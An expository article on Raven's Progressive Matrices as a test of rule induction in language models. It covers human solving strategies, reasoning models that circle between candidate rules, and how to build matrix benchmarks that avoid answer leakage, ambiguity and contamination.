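# Raven's Progressive Matrices as a Test of Rule Induction in Language Models, and the Failure to Settle on a Rule

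## What Raven's matrices ask and what circling means

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal test of abstract reasoning. Each item shows a pattern with one piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing piece from six to eight options. In the harder items, the pattern is usually a 3×3 grid of figures with an empty bottom-right cell. The instructions do not state what governs the pattern, so the test-taker has to work it out from the rest of the pattern and use it to choose the missing piece.

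John C. Raven, an English psychologist, and Lionel Penrose, a geneticist, developed the test in 1936, and Raven published the first version in 1938. Penrose was studying the origins of mental deficiency, and Raven gave a conventional intelligence test to the parents and siblings of affected children, often at home, amid noise and relatives keen to help. He found the conventional test cumbersome and its scores nearly uninterpretable because they combined so many abilities. His own test focuses on one kind of thinking and needs no reading or writing. The standard form has 60 items in five sets of twelve that get harder within each set. An advanced form of 48 items is for adults and adolescents of above-average ability.

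Psychologists use the matrices mainly to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, with little help from earlier learning. The term comes from Raymond Cattell's work in the 1940s. Cattell contrasted fluid intelligence with crystallised intelligence, the vocabulary, facts and practised methods that a person builds up over time.

The distinction explains much of the test's appeal to people who evaluate language models. Models are trained on far more text than anyone could read, so a good exam score may reflect recall more than reasoning. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) criticize ordinary benchmarks for this problem and use Raven-style puzzles partly to address it, some in pictures and some in strings of characters. They justify the strings by arguing that fluid intelligence, by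 definition, does not depend on the medium.

All these puzzles are meant to test rule induction, which is inferring a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. A matrix puzzle is a grid, usually 3×3, with one cell missing. Its rows or columns follow hidden rules, each of which governs an attribute of the cells, such as shape, size, colour, number or (in text versions) string length.

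### How people solve the items

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, worked out in some detail what solvers do. Twelve students at Carnegie Mellon University attempted 34 items from the advanced form, talking aloud while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. A further 22 students solved a similar set in silence and then explained their rules. Five kinds of rule were enough to describe all but two of the 34 items:

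- Constant in a row: the value stays the same across a row and changes from row to row, as when the lines are vertical in the first row and horizontal in the second.
- Quantitative pairwise progression: a size, position or number goes up or down from cell to cell, for instance one black square, then two, then three.
- Figure addition or subtraction: laying the first figure over the second, or taking one away from the other, produces the third.
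- Distribution of three values: each row contains the same three values once each, such as a diamond, a square and a triangle.
- Distribution of two values: an element appears in two cells of a row and is absent from the remaining one.

Many items combine several rules, and the number of rules accounts for much of the difficulty. The average error rate was 16% on items with one rule and 59% on items with three or four. Items are also difficult because the solver has to decide which parts of the cells belong together before finding a rule. If one cell holds a shaded square and the next holds a shaded triangle and an unshaded square, it is not obvious whether to match them by shape or by shading.

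The students found rules one at a time. In items with two rules, they stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. In items with three, the gaps were closer to 24 seconds. They repeatedly looked back over the same cells, and the average number of scans along a row or column rose from 7.2 with one rule to 11 with two and 25 with three. Strong and weak solvers both worked this way, so going back over the grid is not in itself a sign of failure.

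Strong solvers were also better than weak ones at abstraction and at keeping track of what they had found and what remained to explain. The distribution of two values was the hardest rule to abstract because it requires treating an absence as a value. To test whether keeping track mattered, Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Someone who knows the strategy has little rule-finding left to do but must keep track of many subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's test, though the researchers grant that some abstraction required by both tasks probably contributes to the correlation.

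The researchers then built two programs. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. It pursued several rules at once, which became unmanageable when an item had three or four. If its first guess about which figures belonged together was wrong, it had no record of the choice and could not undo it. BETTERAVEN solved all but the two unclassifiable items, like the best student. It could handle more abstract rules, and it had a goal monitor that took rules one at a time in a fixed order, recorded which goals it had met, and withdrew a rule or grouping that had failed. When the researchers impaired the goal monitor so that holding more than three rules pushed goals out of memory, the program solved 11 fewer items, and with room for five rules it solved four fewer.

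They remark in their discussion that a record of failed subgoals reduces fruitless returns to failed paths, which bears directly on language models. Their claim is a plausible reading of the two programs, but none of their damage experiments removed only the backtracking. Both programs also started with a hand-coded description of each cell and a list of possible rules, so they had to recognise rules but not invent them.

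### One puzzle in numbers

A small puzzle illustrates the important steps. Its first two rows are 2 4 6 and 3 5 7, and its third row is 1 3 followed by a gap.

The first row fits both "add 2 each time" and "the third number is the sum of the first two" (2 + 4 = 6). In the taxonomy above, the first is a progression and the second is an addition rule. Each is a candidate rule, meaning that the solver has proposed it but not yet confirmed or rejected it. The choice between them matters because adding 2 puts 5 in the gap, while summing the first two numbers puts 4 there.

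Checking the first row again will not help, because both rules predict a 6 there. In the last cell of the second row, adding 2 predicts 7 and the sum predicts 8. The cell holds a 7, which rules out the sum. This is a decisive check, a comparison with the given cells whose result would reject at least one live candidate rule. The solver can now commit, which means adopting one candidate rule and giving the answer it implies, in this case 5.

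A solver can commit to a rule without proving that no other rule fits. "Add 2" and "the third number is the first plus 4" both fit the two complete rows and give 5 as the answer, so the solver doesn't need to choose between them. Real Raven items also allow more than one rule. Carpenter and colleagues describe a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, which a solver can treat as a rotation of 120 degrees or as three positions that each appear once. Either description is enough to solve the item, and a solver who keeps looking for the single correct one may never settle on a rule.

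### Tokens, traces and limits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Limits on a model's output count tokens regardless of content, so restating a rule uses up the limit at the same rate as testing one.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer. That reasoning, where an evaluator can read it, is called the reasoning trace. In the trace for a matrix puzzle, the model might list the attributes, propose rules, test them on the rows and choose an option.

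The token budget is the number of tokens a model is told or allowed to use for reasoning. It may be only a request. Haznitrama and colleagues stated a budget of 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, depending on the model, in the prompt for their matrix puzzles, but did not enforce it. A model can exceed a stated budget and still answer, whereas a hard output limit cuts the text off. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches that limit, the result is an unfinished run, meaning one that ends without a readable answer.

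### Circling and the things it resembles

Circling means returning to candidate rules already named without making a decisive check or committing to one. Suppose a model working on the number puzzle writes that the first row rises by 2. It then notes that 2 + 4 is also 6, discusses which rule the setter had in mind, returns to the steps of 2, briefly turns to the columns, comes back to the sum, and reaches the output limit. It never checks the two rules' predictions against the second row, which was available from the start.

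The research literature has no settled name for circling. "Overthinking", "rumination" and "circular reasoning" overlap with it, but none means exactly the same thing. The difference matters in the most direct report from matrix puzzles, where Haznitrama and colleagues switched reasoning off for two 2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, because overthinking exhausted the output limits and lowered performance. This shows that reasoning models can run out of output space on Raven-style items, but the cause could have been circling, mechanical repetition, or a slow but genuine search.

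Returning to an earlier idea can be useful. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses "rumination" for the redundant reconsideration of ideas the model has already examined. It reports more rumination on harder problems, and suggests that a moderate amount may serve as self-checking, while too much wastes computation and sometimes reduces accuracy. In a matrix puzzle, useful and redundant returns are fairly easy to distinguish in principle. Going back to "add 2" to try it on the second row tests the rule, while confirming again that it fits the first row doesn't eliminate any rival rules.

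A verbatim loop is the repetition of the same text, which software can detect without interpreting it. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. They tested models on contest mathematics, and one problem asked a small model to pair off twelve letters into two-letter words. The model counted the pairings correctly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and only later began repeating one statement without end. A program that counts repeated strings could entirely miss the earlier phase, which is close to circling, although the model kept returning to a fact rather than to a set of rival rules.

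Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found the same order of events on long arithmetic and recursive puzzles. They took runs that ended in repeated statements and grouped the sentences by the model's internal state while writing them. Well before the wording began to repeat, the sentences were already cycling regularly through the same few groups. This is good evidence that a model can circle the same ideas before it repeats the same text. Because the study used runs that ended in a loop, it doesn't show how often a model circles and then either recovers or runs out of tokens.

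The opposite failure is to commit to a rule too early. On the number puzzle, that means seeing that 2 + 4 = 6, adopting the sum and answering 4. Haznitrama and colleagues give a comparable case from their text puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro counted string lengths of 6, 10 and 13 in the first row and 6, 9 and 12 in the second, wrote of "a potential arithmetic-like progression", and chose the wrong option. The real rule concerned the types of character. The model settled on a progression even though its own counts for the first row go up by 4 and then by 3, which rules out a fixed step.

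A long trace is not enough to identify circling, because a model that commits to a rule early can produce one just as long. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on four adjustable puzzles and found that, on the hardest versions, they often fixated on an early wrong solution and wasted the rest of their token budget. Similarly, the students who struggled in the 1990 experiments often kept looking for a single relation between neighbouring cells when the rule involved all three. To identify circling, the evaluator has to check whether the model is still considering several rules, and whether anything in the text could have eliminated one.

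### What a zero can mean

Raven's scoring gives a point for the right answer and nothing for progress towards it, so a student who found two rules out of three scored the same as one who had found none. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that about half of the errors on items with several rules may have come from incomplete analysis, where the student failed to mention at least one attribute or rule.

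With reasoning models, the gap between finding the rule and scoring can be wider. Imagine three runs on the number puzzle that all score zero. In the first, the model never names a rule that fits both complete rows. In the second, it answers 4. In the third, it writes "add 2" within its first hundred tokens, alternates between that and the sum, and hits the output limit. Only the first is clearly a failure to find the rule. The third model found the rule but never used it, either because it didn't compare the candidates with the second row or because it did and still didn't answer.

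The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes both parts of this pattern as general failings of reasoning models. Models may list many varied solutions without exploring the promising ones far enough, and they may fail to recognise that they have reached a correct answer and keep deliberating. If either happens on a matrix puzzle, the score understates the model's ability to find rules.

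Some evidence from matrix puzzles suggests that reasoning itself can lower a score. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning off in four models, accuracy on multiple-choice text puzzles rose consistently. They attribute this to wrong options derailing long chains of thought. Those models could therefore get more puzzles right than their low scores with reasoning on indicated. But a model can sometimes pick the right answer from eight options without having a rule, so the higher scores don't show that the models had known the rules all along.

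## Choosing or building the puzzles

An evaluator can use published matrix puzzles or generate new ones. Either way, the model should need the grid to find the answer, and the grid should contain enough information to identify a single answer. One of the best-known published sets could be solved without the grid, and randomly generated puzzles sometimes fit more than one answer.

### RAVEN and its four rules

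In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a large set of Raven-style puzzles for machines. A program generates every puzzle, so researchers can produce thousands and know the rules behind each one. A cell holds one to nine simple shapes in one of seven layouts, such as a single shape in the centre or one shape on each side. Rules can govern the number of shapes and their position, type, size and colour. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) lists five types of shape, six sizes and ten shades. The shapes also vary in angle, which no rule governs, so a solver has to ignore it.

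Each governed attribute follows one of four rules. Three of them (constant, progression and distribution of three) are close to rules that Carpenter and colleagues found in the original test. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) specifies that a progression moves in steps of 1 or 2, and that a distribution of three shifts its values one place to the left or right in each new row, so all three values appear in every column as well as every row. The fourth rule, arithmetic, makes the third value in a row the sum or difference of the first two. RAVEN has no counterpart to the original test's distribution of two values.

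Filling in the grid is then mechanical. For a constant rule, the generator that Camposampiero and colleagues built for their extension of the set draws one value per row and copies it across. For a rising progression, it draws a step and the last value of each row, then works backwards to the first. For a distribution of three, it draws three values for the top row and shifts them in the rows below. The same procedure fills the bottom-right cell, which the program then removes to make the puzzle.

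They also write the cells as numbers so that a language model can read them. In this example, each cell has three attributes:

```
(3,5,5)   (6,5,5)   (4,5,5)
(4,3,1)   (3,3,1)   (6,3,1)
(6,1,7)   (4,1,7)      ?
```

The first attribute follows a distribution of three, with 3, 6 and 4 in every row, so the missing value is 3. The other two are constant along each row. The answer is therefore (3,1,7).

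### How the wrong options gave the answer away

RAVEN offers eight options per puzzle. Its generator made each of the seven wrong ones by randomly changing one attribute of the right answer. For the grid above, this might produce (7,1,7), (5,1,7), (3,2,7), (3,4,7), (3,1,5), (3,1,2) and (3,1,9).

A program can solve this puzzle without the grid by counting the values in the answer options. Across the eight options, the first number is 3 six times, the second is 1 six times, and the third is 7 five times. The most common values together give the correct answer, (3,1,7). This works because each wrong option changes only one attribute of the correct answer. If no attribute changes in more than three of the seven wrong options, the right value always has a majority. On such puzzles, counting scores 100% without any reasoning about rules, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

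I-RAVEN, which Sheng Hu and colleagues published in 2021, fixes this with a procedure called an attribute bisection tree. The example grid uses I-RAVEN options, which can be reproduced by starting with the right answer, (3,1,7), and doubling the list three times. The first doubling adds a copy with the first number changed to 7. The second copies both options with the second number changed to 2, and the third copies all four with the third number changed to 5. Each attribute then has two values, each appearing in four of the eight options. Counting therefore no longer favours any option, and the program's expected score on this puzzle falls from 100% to 12.5%.

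Balanced options also make partial knowledge easier to interpret. A solver who works out one attribute of this puzzle can eliminate four options and guess among the other four, for an expected score of 25%. Working out two attributes leaves two options and raises the expected score to 50%. A model that averages about 50% on such puzzles may therefore be missing one rule per item rather than solving half of the items completely.

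RAVEN-FAIR, by Yaniv Benny and colleagues, is another repair. It makes the wrong options depend on the grid, as Urgun and Arı (2025) explain in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*. They tested models on 1,200 of its puzzles without showing any options, so the models had to specify the missing cell for a drawing program. This removes the shortcut entirely but makes grading harder, because a drawing based on sound reasoning could be marked wrong for a small error in shade or size.

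An evaluator can check whether the options in any multiple-choice set leak information about the answer by giving the model the options without the grid and seeing whether it scores clearly above chance. On 200 puzzles with eight options each, guessing gets about 25 right, and 35 or more would happen by luck only about one time in forty.

### Generating puzzles from strings

RAVEN's items are pictures, so a model can fail by misreading a picture even if it has no trouble with the rules. Haznitrama and colleagues generated text puzzles that avoid this problem by filling the cells with strings of characters.

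Their generator draws one rule for the rows and one for the columns. A rule may restrict characters to letters, digits or symbols, or require the number of a certain kind of character, such as vowels, to be even, odd or divisible by some other number. It may hold a length or count constant or increase it by a fixed step. It may also require the characters to be sorted, or a certain kind of character to appear in a certain position.

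The generator then checks whether the two rules are compatible. For example, a row rule about sorting conflicts with a column rule about the first character, because sorting a string moves its characters. If the rules conflict, the generator discards the pair and draws again. Otherwise it combines the two rules into requirements for each of the nine cells and records any further regularity that follows from them.

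The generator fills the cells one at a time. Each new string must differ in at least two positions from the earlier strings in its row and column, so that solvers can't rely on simple repetition. If the generator can't find a suitable string within a set number of attempts, it backtracks.

In a small puzzle built by this recipe, the row rule increases the string length by one from cell to cell, starting at two. The column rule sets the kind of character, with symbols in the first column, letters in the second and digits in the third. The rules are compatible because a string of any length can consist of any kind of character. The length is also constant down each column, which is the sort of further regularity that the generator records.

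```
#%    kqb    7291
&+    wzd    3850
@!    mfs     ?
```

The missing cell needs four digits, and the generator picks a string that fits, such as 6047.

For the multiple-choice version, the generator alters the right answer to make seven wrong options, each of which must break at least one rule. It can swap neighbouring characters to break an order, put a forbidden character in a fixed position, or add, remove or replace characters. In this puzzle the wrong options might be 604, 60471, 60, 6k47, q047, 6+47 and 604#.

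Only one option obeys the rules, but all the wrong ones are variations on it, as they were in RAVEN. Five of the eight options have four characters, and the most common characters in the four positions are 6, 0, 4 and 7. A program that never saw the grid could find the answer by combining those characters. Anyone using these puzzles with options should first test models on the options without the grid. The result would also help explain why four models did better on the multiple-choice version with reasoning switched off, since some of their correct answers may have come from similarities among the options.

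The version with free answers doesn't have this weakness. The generator stores the requirements for the missing cell, and a function checks the model's string against them. For the puzzle above, the function would accept any of the 10,000 strings of four digits. For other puzzles, it checks counts, order, positions or the number of different characters. When a rule requires an even number of vowels, the function rejects strings with none, because otherwise a solver could satisfy the rule by leaving vowels out.

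Haznitrama and colleagues also gave nine people 15 puzzles in each format. The participants averaged 43% with options and 44% with free answers, so the puzzles are solvable but difficult. It isn't clear from these averages whether people failed because the rules were hard to find or because some grids supported another answer.

### Puzzles with more than one answer

The checking function compares an answer with the rules that built the puzzle. A solver who finds a different rule that fits every given cell may still get no credit. The number puzzle from the previous section becomes ambiguous if its second row repeats the first:

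```
2   4   6
2   4   6
1   3   ?
```

Suppose the first two rows of a puzzle are both 2 4 6 and the third is 1 3 ?. Adding 2 each time gives 5, and summing the first two numbers gives 4. Both rules fit both complete rows, so the given cells can't rule out either one. A model that alternated between the two until it ran out of tokens would look as if it were circling, but it wouldn't have missed a decisive check, because the puzzle doesn't contain one. Changing the second row to 3 5 7 would provide that check, since 3 and 5 sum to 8, not 7.

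Strictly speaking, no finite puzzle has a unique rule, because a sufficiently complicated formula can fit the given cells and any number someone writes in the gap. People find alternative rules in practice. *Learning Critical Testing Literacy Through Puzzles* (2026), a report on software testing workshops, discusses a number sequence in which each line describes the one before. Students proposed other rules for it based on the Fibonacci sequence, Morse code and polynomials.

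Designers therefore need a way to choose between rules, and they usually prefer the simplest. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 1, 2 becomes 2, 4 and 3, 4 becomes 6, 8. The intended rule is to double each number, but a complicated polynomial could also fit. They define the simplest rule as the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that carries out the rule. No general procedure can compute this length, so they use a language model to judge whether a solver's stated rule is the simplest general one, needlessly complicated or invalid.

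Simplicity doesn't clearly settle the ambiguous puzzle, because the result depends on what the evaluator measures. As instructions for filling the last cell, "the second number plus 2" and "the second number plus the first" are about equally short. But a description of the whole grid is shorter with the rule of adding 2. It needs the first number of each row and the size of the step, or four numbers, while the sum rule needs two numbers per row, or six. By this measure 5 is the better answer. The sum rule needs more numbers because it doesn't explain why the second number is 2 more than the first in all three rows.

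That is a good reason to prefer 5, and many designers would probably accept it. But a solver who answers 4 hasn't contradicted anything in the grid. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find and use a decisive check should leave this puzzle out.

Human judgement can also break ties between rules. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) contains 200 puzzles in which solvers infer a transformation from pairs of coloured grids. When several rules fit the examples, the correct one is the rule that is most natural to people and takes the least mental effort. One puzzle represents Kepler's second law. Chen, Wang and Wang acknowledge that its irregular lines might seem to allow several answers, and they resolve this by always preferring straight lines. Only one of six participants solved it. The puzzle is also very abstract, so the result doesn't show that ambiguity was the problem. Still,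 a convention like this helps only the solvers who share it.

A proof that a puzzle has only one answer may also guarantee less than an evaluator needs. Ma and colleagues require every generated rule to be reversible, and prove that each input then has exactly one correct output. This rules out certain faulty puzzles, but it assumes the rule is already known. For example, adding 2 to the second number turns 1, 3 into 1, 5, while adding the first number to the second turns the same pair into 1, 4. Both operations are reversible, so the proof can't show which one the examples support.

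A more useful screen is to enumerate the rules that a solver might reasonably try:

1. List the rules with all their settings, such as progressions of −2, −1, 1 and 2.
2. For each attribute, keep the rules that fit both complete rows and the given part of the third.
3. Use each remaining rule to fill the gap.
4. Accept the puzzle if all the remaining rules give the same value.

On the ambiguous puzzle, the constant rule fails. The difference rule fails because 2 minus 4 isn't 6, and the distribution of three fails because the third row contains new values. The progression by 2 and the sum remain, but they give different answers, 5 and 4, so the screen rejects the puzzle. It accepts the version with 3 5 7, where only the progression remains.

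A rejected puzzle may still work as multiple choice if only one of the competing values is among the options. In string puzzles with free answers, a rival rule that only adds a requirement to the intended rules is harmless. For example, someone who notices that no string in the small puzzle repeats a character, and so writes four different digits, is still marked correct. The rival rules to look for are those that allow strings the intended rules forbid.

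Random generation produces enough ambiguous puzzles to make preventing them worthwhile. Under the sampling steps that Camposampiero and colleagues describe, with ten possible values, a progression of +2 starts each row at a random number from 0 to 5. A row that starts at 2 (2, 4, 6) also fits the sum rule, which happens one time in six. Both complete rows start at 2 in one case in 36. The two rules then give different answers unless the third row also starts at 2, so about 2.3% of these progressions are ambiguous. Using a thousand possible values cuts this overlap between the two rules to about one in a million.

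The screen can only find rules on its list, so a small pilot would help. Whenever a person or model in the pilot gives an unlisted rule that fits the grid, the evaluator can add it to the list and screen the set again.

### Public puzzles and familiar rules

Camposampiero and colleagues warn that the RAVEN and I-RAVEN test puzzles and their solutions are openly available online. A model that memorized an answer in training doesn't have to search for a rule, which could raise its score and hide a tendency to go back and forth between rules without settling on one.

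The organisers of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, withhold some of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a public training set, a private set of 120 puzzles and a "semi-private" set of another 120. The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but the organisers have run them through commercial models, which creates some risk of a leak. An evaluator who sends private puzzles to a company's model takes the same risk, so it's safer to generate a new batch for each round of testing.

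Comparing scores on public and private puzzles can reveal contamination if the two sets are equally difficult. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, made this comparison for 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from the public and private tasks correlated at about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public ones. This is evidence against contamination in that benchmark, but not in matrix puzzles that have been online for years.

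Intelligence tests have produced a larger gap. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, the 2025 model o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway test and 116 on an unpublished test of pattern recognition. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 95 and 64, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 106 and 97. Prior exposure to the public test could explain these gaps, but so could a difference in difficulty or format. The testers gave no margins of error.

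New puzzles can still use familiar rules. Li tested how much this matters by leaving some rules out of training. The study used I-RAVEN, so the programs couldn't rely on unbalanced options. One training set left out every puzzle in which any attribute followed a progression. Another left out arithmetic rules as well. Li tested the programs separately on the rules they had seen and on the omitted ones. Li trained one program, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), from scratch on text descriptions of the puzzles. The other two, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, worked from images. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles the programs answered correctly.

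| Program | Without progression: familiar rules | Without progression: omitted rule | Without progression and arithmetic: familiar rules | Without progression and arithmetic: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.62 | 47.00 | 93.42 | 31.47 |
| CoPINet | 58.45 | 30.29 | 72.75 | 16.13 |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.91 | 36.43 | 77.43 | 23.93 |

The transformer's accuracy fell by about half when one rule was new and by two thirds when two were new. CoPINet ended up with an accuracy close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Li concludes that the programs relied more on memorised patterns than on abstract reasoning.

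The transformer's partial success on an omitted rule may not mean much either. On puzzles with a single central shape, it predicted 96.88% of the answer's tokens correctly but chose the right option only 45.31% of the time. Li points out that the options often differ by only one or two tokens. With I-RAVEN's balanced options, a program that guesses one attribute and gets the rest right would score about 50%. The transformer's 47% is therefore what we might expect if it could handle the familiar attributes but not the new rule.

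The two image programs did better on familiar rules when their training left out two rules than when it left out one. Li suggests that the smaller variety of rules made the puzzles easier to learn. If so, an evaluator shouldn't compare scores from sets with different mixtures of rules.

These were small programs trained only on matrix puzzles, so we can't infer from their scores how far a large language model's score would fall. The scores do show that a program can get above 90% on puzzles with balanced options and still fail when the rule is new. All four RAVEN rules may be in a large language model's training data, and an outside evaluator can't remove them. But the evaluator can add puzzles with rules from outside RAVEN, such as the distribution of two values, and report the scores on those separately.

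## Presenting the puzzles and reading the scores

An evaluator has to decide how to present the puzzles to a model and how the model will answer. The grid can be a picture, a table of numbers or a set of character strings. The model can choose one of eight options or produce the missing cell itself. These choices change which abilities the task requires and can greatly affect the score. One model discussed below scored 17.5 percentage points lower when it had to write its answer instead of choosing it.

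### Pictures, numbers and strings

Before searching for rules in a picture puzzle, the solver has to perceive the picture, which means dividing it into objects, separating their attributes and ignoring any attribute that no rule governs.

Giving the model numbers removes most of this work. In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues take the attribute values directly from the I-RAVEN files and give them to the model. Researchers call this oracle perception because the model receives what a perfect observer would have seen. The conversion also filters out the irrelevant attributes. They use numbers instead of verbal descriptions because numbers had produced better scores in earlier work.

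They also compare two ways of laying out the numbers. An "entangled" prompt gives every attribute of every cell at once. A "disentangled" prompt gives a single attribute, so the model solves three small puzzles in place of one. For the grid of number triples in the previous section, the first of the three would be:

```
3   6   4
4   3   6
6   4   ?
```

Camposampiero and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 93.2% of ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles with disentangled prompts and 74.8% with entangled ones. Both scores use a majority vote over seven answers to each prompt. Carpenter and colleagues had argued that Raven's test partly measures the ability to keep track of several rules. With disentangled prompts, the evaluator's program keeps track of them, so the 93.2% mostly reflects how well GPT-4 finds one rule at a time.

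Strings of characters fall somewhere between pictures and numbers. The solver doesn't have to interpret an image, but it has to notice for itself which attributes might matter, such as length, the number of vowels or alphabetical order. Strings also make exact counting difficult because a token often spans several characters, so a model can have the right rule and still miscount the vowels. An evaluator can check for this by asking the model, in a separate prompt, for the length and character counts of a few cells.

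The layout of the figures matters too. Hersche and colleagues use only puzzles with one shape per cell. Earlier work had found that GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, scored higher on some layouts with several shapes, even though these look harder, and that a model could keep a high score on those layouts while seeing only the last row of the grid. A model that doesn't need the first two rows isn't inferring a rule from examples. Researchers can check for this by removing those rows and measuring how far the score falls, which, like the options-only test in the previous section, is easy to run.

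### Building the answer or eliminating options

People solve multiple-choice matrices in two main ways. In constructive matching, they work out the missing cell from the grid and then look for it among the options. In response elimination, they compare the options with the grid one by one and discard those that don't fit. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (von Gugelberg, 2026) traces the distinction to work by the psychologist Richard Snow about 50 years ago. Snow recorded people's eye movements and asked them how they had solved the items. Strong solvers studied the grid closely and then scanned the options quickly, while weaker ones kept switching between the grid and the options.

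Later studies had similar results. In *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, Niebaum and Munakata (2023) tracked the eye movements of 6-year-olds, 9-year-olds and adults. In all three groups, scanning along rows and columns was associated with higher scores, and looking at the options early and often was associated with lower ones. In von Gugelberg's own study of 300 people, those who reasoned better spent a larger share of their time on the grid and switched to the options less often. This doesn't prove that constructive matching causes higher scores, because the strategy requires more working memory, and people with more of it may both use the strategy and score well for that reason.

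What people do on harder items is less clear. Some studies found a shift towards eliminating answer options, as one would expect if solvers ran out of working memory, and others found the opposite. Niebaum and Munakata found that on harder problems, adults and 9-year-olds scanned the rows and columns more and also relied more on the answer options.

Many people combine the strategies. They find one rule, discard the options that break it, and return to the grid for the next. This can be efficient with I-RAVEN's balanced options, because each rule found this way removes half of the remaining options. In a model's reasoning trace, repeated visits to the options aren't evidence of circling if each visit removes some of them.

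Test designers dislike elimination because it can let people answer without working out the rules. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, note that most matrix tests let people find the right option by ruling out the others based on superficial features, and they designed a 48-item test to make this harder. Another solution is to have people build the missing cell themselves. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* cites evidence that this makes matrices a better measure of reasoning. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* reports broad evidence that scores are more valid when people use constructive matching than when they eliminate options.

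An evaluator can make a model use constructive matching and still keep the answer options. Hersche and colleagues do this with what they call the predictive approach, in which the model sees only the grid and predicts the missing values. A program then picks the option that shares the most values with the prediction. In their discriminative approach, the model sees the grid and the options together and returns the number of an option. The predictive approach prevents the model from working backwards from the options, but it still gives some credit for partial knowledge, because a partly correct prediction may match two options equally well and the program then has to pick between them.

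A lucky guess is very unlikely when a model must produce its own answer instead of choosing from options, but the grading has to be sound. Urgun and Arı had models draw the missing cell. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 46.9% right in the best of five single-attempt runs. Of its wrong answers, 29% followed sound reasoning and differed from the right drawing only in small details. Graders can avoid most disputes over such answers by comparing attribute values or checking a string against stored rules.

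The most informative design presents the same puzzles with and without answer options. If a model succeeds only when it sees the options, it may be eliminating wrong ones or exploiting similarities among them. If it succeeds only without them, the wrong options may be misleading it.

### The dispute over digit matrices

Much of the debate about language models and Raven's test goes back to a study of GPT-3. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, invented the digit matrix, a grid of bracketed digits with rules modelled on those of Raven's standard test. A journal published the study in 2023. A digit matrix with two rules might look like this:

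```
[5 1]   [5 3]   [5 5]
[2 2]   [2 4]   [2 6]
[8 3]   [8 5]   [   ]
```

The left digit stays the same across each row and the right digit rises by 2, so the answer is 8 7. Other problems use a distribution of three values or a logical rule, such as one in which a cell contains every digit found in the other two cells of its row.

GPT-3 received the puzzles with no instructions or examples. It did better than the average of 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on every type of problem. Its lead was much larger when both chose from options (6.27 times the students' odds of a correct answer) than when both had to produce the answer (1.88 times). Some students did better than GPT-3, and one answered everything correctly.

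Webb and colleagues also found that people and GPT-3 tended to struggle with the same problems. Both did worse on progressions and on problems that combined several different rules. The correlation between their scores across problem types was modest, at 0.39, but it supported the claim that GPT-3 was doing something like human analogy.

Webb and colleagues raise the objection that digits remove the perceptual work. In a visual matrix, the solver has to find the objects and separate their attributes, whereas GPT-3 received them already separated. They reply that the students' error rates on digit matrices were very similar to those of another group on Raven's original pictures, which suggests that both versions require the same core reasoning.

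That is good evidence that the perceptual work seemed easy for students, but it doesn't show that it would be easy for a model. Digits also make it clear which parts of the cells belong together, and Carpenter and colleagues found that working this out was a source of difficulty. In the example above, the left digit in one cell always corresponds to the left digit in the others. Scrambling these positions in some of the logic problems multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.52 for people and by 0.06 for GPT-3. This fits the objection, but GPT-3 was also more sensitive than people to progressions and to the number of different rules, so scrambling may not have been a special weakness. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) uses the digit matrices as its running example of the broader problem of relating a model's correct answers to human reasoning.

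Critics also suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar material in its training data. They first tested this on letter strings, another of the study's tasks. In a typical problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Hodel and West, and separately Lewis and Mitchell, shuffled the alphabet and found that models did worse.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the digit matrices were new, so similar puzzles could not have been in the training data. They blamed the letter-string failures on counting, because a model has to work out each letter's position in a list to find the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people. Its explanations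 were usually accurate, and 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in the earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell.

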